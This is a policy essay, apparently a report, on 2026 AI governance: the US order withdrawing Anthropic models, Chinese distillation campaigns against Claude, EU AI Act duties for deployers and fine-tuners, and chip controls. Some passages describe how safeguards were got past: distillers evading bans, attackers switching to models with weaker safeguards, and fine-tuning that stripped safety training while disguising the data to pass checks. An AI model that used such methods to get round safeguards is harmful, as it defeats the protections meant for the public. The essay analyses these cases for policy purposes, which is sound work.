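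The shutdown did not affect comparable models from other developers. Anthropic tested the findings in Amazon's report on several other models and found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an older Claude model could identify the same software flaws. Moonshot AI releases open-weight models, which an order against an American host cannot withdraw. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government has not published an assessment confirming or contradicting it. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to stop attackers from finding the reported flaws.

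Legitimate users suffered most of the harm. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while doing vital research. The models had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many users could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. Mythos 5 was harder to replace for defenders who needed its particular strengths.

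The order may reduce trust abroad in the longer term. A spokesman for the European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral AI. If foreign customers move to models that the US government cannot switch off, it will have less control the next time. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and it is too early to tell whether it has led many customers to move.

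### A government power to block releases

The episode does not refute the case for letting a government block a release. A developer earns money from a model while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so it should not be the only judge of whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic was preparing to go public when, by the government's account, it refused to withdraw Fable 5. Officials may also have intelligence about attackers that the company lacks.

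Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

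Anthropic has an interest in a process that also binds its competitors, but its complaint about the process behind this order was reasonable. It received no written evidence, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, saying it proved the Pentagon right. These facts don't show that the order was retaliation, but they do explain why Anthropic and its customers would want the reasons in writing.

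Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking about much of what a fair process would include. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what tests supported the decision, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, whether officials had held other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard, and who could lift the order and on what criteria.

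A new law would need to set how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards must be before the law applies. Anthropic doubts that anyone can build model safeguards that are impossible to bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the same point and warns that requiring perfect control may rule out useful frontier models.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same thing. Sacks's description implies a much higher score. A shared scale would clarify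 what they disagree about, but someone independent of both the developer and the White House would still have to do the scoring.

The government has since set up a review, but not the kind Anthropic asked for. The executive order of 2 June had already told federal agencies to create a voluntary process for "covered frontier models", a category based on advanced cyber abilities. Developers may give government testers access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

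*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that White House officials went through a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. The capability thresholds and the list of trusted partners are not public either. Keeping some tests secret is sensible, since a published test could show attackers what to look for. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who gets early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will favour the dominant firms.

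Under the review, officials can find a problem before customers depend on the model, which is an important improvement on the June order. Review before release also matters for American open-weight models, because nobody can hold them back afterwards. But a developer can decline to take part. The executive order disclaims any power to require a licence, yet Commerce imposed a licence requirement under export law ten days later. Unless Congress or a court limits that use of export law, a developer that passes the voluntary review could still receive another "is informed" letter after launch.

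## Distillation of Claude and the limits of customer screening

Hosted access keeps a model's weights private, but competitors can still copy some of its abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In 2026 it accused seven Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale anyway, mostly through fake accounts and middlemen.

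### How distillation transfers a capability

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the responses, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token the teacher wrote more probable. Responses that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the method as well as the answer. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at a task and use those grades in further training.

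Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors secretly distilling its models without permission, which it calls "illicit distillation".

Distillation needs far less computation than original training because the student already has a broad knowledge of language and facts. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time and first trains on 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. One pass through 29 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 500 times less. A real project might need several passes and much more practice afterwards, but the student's developer also avoids many of the failed experiments that the teacher's developer ran.

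The follower still needs the first, expensive training run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for limits on chip exports, since a follower needs advanced chips to use the answers. The answers also do not contain the teacher's weights or design, and a student cannot learn abilities that the prompts never bring out.

Distillation does not reliably transfer safeguards either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The model gains general reasoning ability that applies to many tasks, without the teacher's refusals or the filters around it.

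### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, its first such accusations. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September it also accused Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts.

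| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before the February report | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before the February report | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before the February report | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
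| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they should not be added. SenseTime has no count because it bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resold or relayed access to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Customers who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot AI saved some of the exchanges for training.

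Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In April, a White House memorandum described the distillation of American models as a national security concern. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies assessed that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok.

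The agencies' support makes it more likely that the campaigns took place. The exact counts are harder to verify because they depend on account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three developers named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and Zhipu did not immediately respond when Anthropic repeated its accusations in October.

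Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, defended the accused companies in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. He is right about the technique, but his point does not address the charge of using false identities and stolen payment cards. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

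### What 29 million exchanges would cost

If each of the 29 million exchanges in the June letter produced 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be 29 billion tokens. At $20 to $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $0.6 to $0.7 million, excluding prompt charges and any discounts or resellers' fees.

The estimated cost depends mainly on the length of the answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens because they included long reasoning, the cost would rise to about $6 to $7 million. At 1,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges in the September report would cost $3 to $3.8 million. Shared subscriptions and stolen cards could lower the actual cost.

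Any of these sums is small for a company of Alibaba's size. In a letter quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic called the result "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", because the copied abilities had cost American companies far more to develop. Higher prices would therefore do little to stop a well-funded copier but would hurt ordinary customers.

### How much of China's progress it explains

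The low cost of copying does not show how much it improved Chinese models. The three US agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. In its own experiments, Anthropic found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But these sources are all American officials or a competitor of the Chinese companies, and none of them gives the benefit in months. The Institute for Progress estimates it at about six and a half months, but on thin evidence.

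Independent evidence is scarce. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treated the size of the benefit as the main question raised by the February accusations and noted that prominent early research on reasoning had also built on Gemini.

Sceptics have a good case that Chinese developers' own work explains more of their models' capability than distillation does. To build a strong model by distillation, a company still needs a capable base model, enough chips, and engineers who can select useful answers and train on them. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, by practising tasks with checkable answers, without first studying worked examples. The US agencies maintain that DeepSeek also used American models' answers for R1. They dispute its reported training cost of $5.6 million,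 saying that it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Both DeepSeek's own training methods and distillation could have contributed to R1.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from original work. The House report cites an American developer's finding that this open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, about five months after Anthropic withheld that model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so Zhipu probably didn't copy the ability directly from it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers wrote their own hacking challenges from public data on software flaws, then collected another American model's solutions.

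If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to American ones, the gap should widen once American developers block most of it. The next year may therefore provide better evidence of distillation's importance than any published so far, although new chip limits or Chinese discoveries could obscure the effect.

### How providers screen customers

A provider can check a customer's identity, location, payment method and owners before giving them access. Afterwards, it can watch for patterns such as constant use day and night, or many accounts that behave alike. Anthropic requires identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail.

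A distiller can make each account look fairly ordinary. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, divided among 25,000 accounts over 45 days, average about 26 per account each day, which a busy person could send. Use was much heavier at the peak, when Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 860 per account, which would be unusual for one person but normal for a company's software.

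The content of a request often doesn't reveal distillation either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Banning accounts one at a time does not help much. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them. This approach still misses a company that buys transcripts, because the requests may come from legitimate users who don't know that a middleman is saving their conversations.

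Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims much better results in October from protecting Claude's answers. Early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The company had stopped new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, trained a filter to recognise attempts to extract that reasoning, and set stricter limits on users who kept trying. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

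These measurements are Anthropic's own and cover reasoning taken from its own platform, excluding any extraction it did not detect. Anthropic admits it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences, and it expects attackers to adapt.

Stronger defences at one provider can also send attackers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber skills but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

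### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

Some Chinese companies can buy American models openly. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it believes have links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts only what the Pentagon can buy.

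Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how the three American providers set different limits on access. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access from mainland China and Hong Kong, but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules. Anthropic also limits access from China and Hong Kong, and its ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries is the strictest of the three policies.

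One argument for selling to a known subsidiary is that the provider knows whose account to watch. A ban may push the same buyer towards resellers, who hide that information. But a customer the provider can identify may still misuse the model. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI said after the Financial Times contacted it that it had suspended Alibaba-affiliated API users the month before on suspicion of distillation.

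### The comparison with spyware vendors

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compares this problem to the failure of country-based controls on spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. The think tank's study of the industry from 1992 to 2024 found that vendors systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to avoid restrictions at home. For example, when Israel restricted QuaDream, the vendor used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers.

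The Atlantic Council wants governments to regulate the whole market, including subsidiaries, resellers and investors, instead of adding companies to a restricted list one at a time. AI resellers and business customers would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. Officials would track executives and owners of restricted companies who move to new ones, screen investment in offensive AI, and coordinate the rules with allies.

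The comparison works well for the Singapore subsidiaries, where honest disclosure would reveal the parent company and let a provider or government decide what to allow. It works less well for false accounts, because a distiller using stolen identities has already decided to break the rules and can lie on a disclosure form, whereas a spyware vendor sets up a subsidiary to make its business legal. Requiring large resellers to verify their customers and accept audits by the developer could still help, but small resellers can disappear and return under another name.

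### Costs to privacy and research

Screening works best when the provider knows a lot about its users. Identity checks require personal documents, which can be stolen, and people without accepted documents may lose access. Monitoring can also expose private conversations. A Kimi user uploaded surveillance footage, and someone sent DeepSeek live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could describe both because the Chinese developers of those services had passed the requests to Claude, and Anthropic investigated them. The developers caused that exposure, but it shows how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to use its service.

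Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its anti-distillation system, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a provider handling 100 million legitimate requests a day would block 100,000 of them. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, so some innocent users may pay for a refusal. Some developers also had to update their software to work with the new defences.

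Researchers who train models are the most likely to resemble distillers. According to a Russian-language article, *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), a doctoral student in Hong Kong said that Anthropic had ended his sessions and moved him to an older model when he used Claude to manage training experiments with an open model. Anthropic had not commented, and nobody has confirmed his account or the reason for the restrictions.

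Hidden restrictions are worse for research than an open refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it announced that it would quietly make the model less effective for some work on competing models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Willison, 2026). The US agencies likewise advise providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This makes stolen data less reliable, but a legitimate researcher caught by mistake could unknowingly publish wrong results.

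### Proposed sanctions and laws

In late July the US Treasury announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions, after speculation that Moonshot AI had used American models to train Kimi K3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

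Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much on its own. Zhipu was already on the list when, by Anthropic's account, it ran its campaigns in 2026. The list restricts exports, and whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is still unsettled. Financial sanctions could do more harm to a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but they would not recover data it had already collected.

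Congress has not passed a law on distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill against copying American models. The November House report recommends that companies and agencies share more threat information and that the government penalize illicit extraction.

One Republican and one Democrat introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in the House on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

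## The EU AI Act's duties on deploying firms

Customer screening is meant to catch the few customers who misuse a model, but most are firms using AI for lawful work. The European Union regulates some of that work directly. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on the company that develops a model, the firm that builds a product from it and the firm that uses the product. A bank or hospital can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has never trained a model.

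### Model providers, system providers and deployers

A provider of a general-purpose model develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model the information they need, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, must also test the models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

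A provider of an AI system turns a model into a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Most of the provider's duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if the provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or credit. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

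A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Before first using such a system to assess people's credit, a deployer must also examine how it is likely to affect those people's fundamental rights.

### A bank that assesses credit

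Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tunes it on old loan files and uses it to assess mortgage applicants. The developer remains the model's provider. The bank has built a high-risk system for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer of that system.

| Firm | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data, risk assessment, incident reports, security |
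| Bank, as builder | Provider of a high-risk system | Conformity assessment, technical documentation, a design that allows human oversight |
| Bank, as user | Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, trained overseers, monitoring, logs, assessment of effects on rights |

The bank is a provider because of what it uses the model for, not because it fine-tuned the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on a licensed chat system without retraining it. The tool sends job applications to the system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. That company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose.

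Whether a model is high-risk also depends on the type of loan. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat mortgages and basic bank accounts as essential services, but not premium credit cards. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a bank uses it for mortgages but not when it uses it for premium cards. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft covers both judging whether someone can and will pay and calculating a score that represents this, so the bank could not avoid the rules by producing only a score. Leaving the final decision to a loan officer would not exempt the system either. Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement does not change that purpose.

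To meet its duties, the bank needs information that only the model's developer has. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text of the rules on shared responsibility, requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. If the bank instead adapts a finished product, such as a chat assistant, the assistant's provider must hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system. The provider can easily add that restriction to its terms. A bank that converted the assistant anyway would have all of a provider's duties and much less help in meeting them.

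The bank could instead buy a finished credit tool from a specialist vendor. The vendor would then be the provider, and the bank would be only a deployer unless it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it. A modification is likely to be substantial if it affects the system's risks or purpose in a way the original conformity assessment did not anticipate. Schnurr's example is a retailer that extends a tool for screening job applicants to internal promotions, feeds it new kinds of data and adds video analysis. He is less sure about a firm that retrains a tool on recent data of the same kind or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. A bank that lowered the score needed for a loan would face similar uncertainty.

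General assistants are even harder to classify. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives one to all its staff and some of them use it to summarise and compare job applications. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The series in which his paper appeared had support or contributions from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a higher threshold. But the warning is reasonable, because a firm cannot easily do a conformity assessment for every task its employees might use an assistant for.

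### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

Most of the bank's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them by 16 months, according to the National Law Review.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines, and the enforcement powers of national authorities |
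| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems, including credit assessment and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

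Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. This should make compliance cheaper, since without them a bank would have to work out for itself what counts as accurate or robust enough. But until December 2027, mortgage applicants assessed by an AI system will lack most of the Act's protection, although data protection law still applies. One general duty is already in force, requiring providers and deployers to help their staff understand the AI systems they use.

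In the first year, the Commission was lenient with model developers that had signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models but not yet carried out all of it, treating them as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. National enforcement may be less even, because it can begin only where a member state has set up its supervisory authority. In December 2026, the developer of the bank's model can already be fined for breaking its duties, while the bank still has a year to prepare for its own.

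### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning could also make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose, as a rule of thumb, that a downstream developer becomes a model provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

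Training the bank's model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is one third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^23 FLOP would be 1 per cent of the threshold, and a bank would probably use far less. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the bank trains it once on a million loan files of 1,000 tokens each, the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/17,000 of the threshold.

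Developers often keep secret how much computation they used, so a bank may not know the figure. If the bank cannot estimate it either, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table applies this rule to a fine-tune of 10^23 FLOP.

| Original model | Line in FLOP | Does the fine-tune exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, known | 10^25 | No |
| Systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
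| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, known | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| No systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The last two rows could describe the same model. A firm that fine-tunes it stays well below the threshold if the developer discloses the training computation, but the same work makes the firm a model provider if the developer keeps that figure secret and nobody can estimate it.

A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the firm must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission. A firm can also become a model provider without any fine-tuning if it builds a model into a product that it sells in the EU and the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market.

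The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation, and it did not want to discourage work on either large or small models. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present and may change the rule. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Small changes with large effects

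The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while preserving most of its abilities. One team fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service so that it followed harmful instructions, and got past OpenAI's checks by disguising the training data. Another found that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, so a downstream developer might do this without noticing.

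Small changes can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark results more than five times the training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. For the bank's model, 1 per cent is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the threshold. A gain equivalent to five times the training computation would make the model perform on the relevant benchmark like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

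A gain on one benchmark is not a general gain, and developers may already have built some of these techniques into newer models. But several of the techniques involve no training. A downstream developer can write better prompts or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and use tools. Neither counts under the one-third rule.

Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of harm from modified models surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused the harm. They think people probably used modified image models to make some pornographic and political deepfakes, but cannot confirm it.

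### Whether to regulate downstream developers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with these risks. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits after harm has occurred.

Direct rules would let a regulator act against someone who had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to do so. But the rules would cover a very large and varied group, from individual programmers to multinational companies. Many of these developers would not know enough about the original model to test their changes properly, and the cost of complying could drive small firms out of the market.

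The original developers are fewer and better funded. They could watch for people who fine-tune a model on weapons data, check customers before allowing large modifications, or leave a safety margin for changes others are likely to make. These measures work mainly for hosted models and are mostly impractical once the weights are public. A developer that fears punishment for its customers' changes might also forbid useful ones or monitor customers too closely. If the rules applied only to original developers, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was barred from doing itself.

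Lawsuits address harm that has already happened, so they carry less risk of overregulation. But victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless, because the developer knows far more than they do about how the model works.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and include downstream risks in any rules for the original developers. Governments would meanwhile track whether modified models were causing harm. If enough harm occurred, governments would add duties for a small group of downstream developers who had modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to think they had made it unacceptably dangerous. These developers would have to register and then show that their changes were safe or that they had contained the risk.

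This test identifies dangerous modifications better than the one-third rule does. The bank's fine-tuning would not meet it unless the bank had weakened the safeguards on purpose or had some other reason to expect serious danger. Someone who removed the refusals from a powerful model would meet it however little computation they used. But a registration duty depends on people reporting themselves, and those who remove safeguards to commit crimes will not, so in their case the duty would mainly give prosecutors an additional charge.

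### The arguments over deployer duties

Most deployers never modify a model, but they know how they use it, which is the main reason to regulate them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer may know its model's weaknesses but not what a bank will do with it. The bank knows who its applicants are and what happens to those it wrongly refuses. The harm also occurs where the model is used, so the bank may be the first to learn of it.

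Sometimes only the deployer can see how all the AI systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how soon to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second system. The recalibration need not count as a substantial modification, and the hospital is best placed to notice the problem.

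Firms that deploy AI in sensitive fields often already have a regulator. A financial regulator knows how banks make loans and can examine an AI system as part of that work. In Britain, financial rules make individual senior managers responsible for what their firms do. Lawmakers can add AI duties to this existing supervision without creating a new authority for every industry.

The strongest objection is that a deployer cannot control the parts of a system it cannot see. The hospital may notice that its alarms have changed but be unable to find out why. Reed and colleagues argue that knowledge and control are spread along the supply chain, so it makes little sense to hold one company solely responsible. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but give its suppliers a share based on what they know and can prevent.

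AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make this division harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch and that each company has a clear role. An agent may take on a high-risk task, such as comparing job candidates, even though no one chose it for that purpose. Schnurr doubts that the existing rule on changes of purpose can deal with this.

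Another objection concerns the number of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. Fairly few models exceed even the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above it, with another 126 possible, and one company may have several.

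Far more firms use these models than develop them. One Microsoft service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, or at least 1,800 for each frontier developer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate. The figure is old, covers a single supplier and includes organisations outside the EU, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of the task. Many of these organisations would not be using AI for high-risk purposes, and the Act reduces the work by concentrating on those that are.

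Deployer duties can also slow useful adoption. A large bank can spread the cost of a conformity assessment over many loans, but a small lender may decide to keep its old software or buy a finished tool from a large vendor. If the old software makes worse or less fair decisions, applicants lose too. But clear duties may make customers more willing to trust AI, and the documentation that developers must provide could help small firms choose a suitable model. There is little evidence yet on which effect will be larger, because the main duties have not taken effect.

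Deployer duties are worth having for decisions such as credit and hiring, where the danger comes from how a firm uses the system and a regulator can find the firm. These duties should depend on whether suppliers give firms enough information, so the Act's exemption for suppliers that rule out high-risk use is a weak point.

### Lawful users and everyone else

Deployer rules have little effect on who can obtain a capability. They change how a bank uses a model and may delay its decision to adopt one, but the model remains available. They also constrain only people who accept the law's authority or whom a regulator can reach. A foreign intelligence service will not carry out a conformity assessment, nor will a criminal who downloads a model to write fake loan applications.

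The rules can make lawful users harder to attack or less likely to cause accidents, for example by requiring a bank to monitor its systems and have trained people oversee them. This helps once a capability has spread, but it depends on the deployer noticing a problem in time.

The Act's duties on model providers influence the spread of capability more than its duties on deploying firms do. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the models against theft and assess and reduce severe risks, and releasing the weights openly does not exempt them. These duties can affect a dangerous capability while the developer still controls it, before anyone has bought or downloaded the model.

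## US controls on AI chips and rented computing power

The EU can fine a model provider that sells in Europe, but it has little power over a developer that doesn't. That developer still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a competitive model, and most of the best chips depend on American technology. Since 2022 the United States has used this dependence to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy. In November 2026 it extended the limits to computing power that they rent in other countries.

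### Why chips became a control point

Anyone can copy a research paper or a set of model weights in minutes, but someone has to make, ship and install a chip, so officials can count shipments and inspect buildings. Very few firms design and make the most advanced chips. A large training run needs thousands of them working together, with a power supply that is hard to hide.

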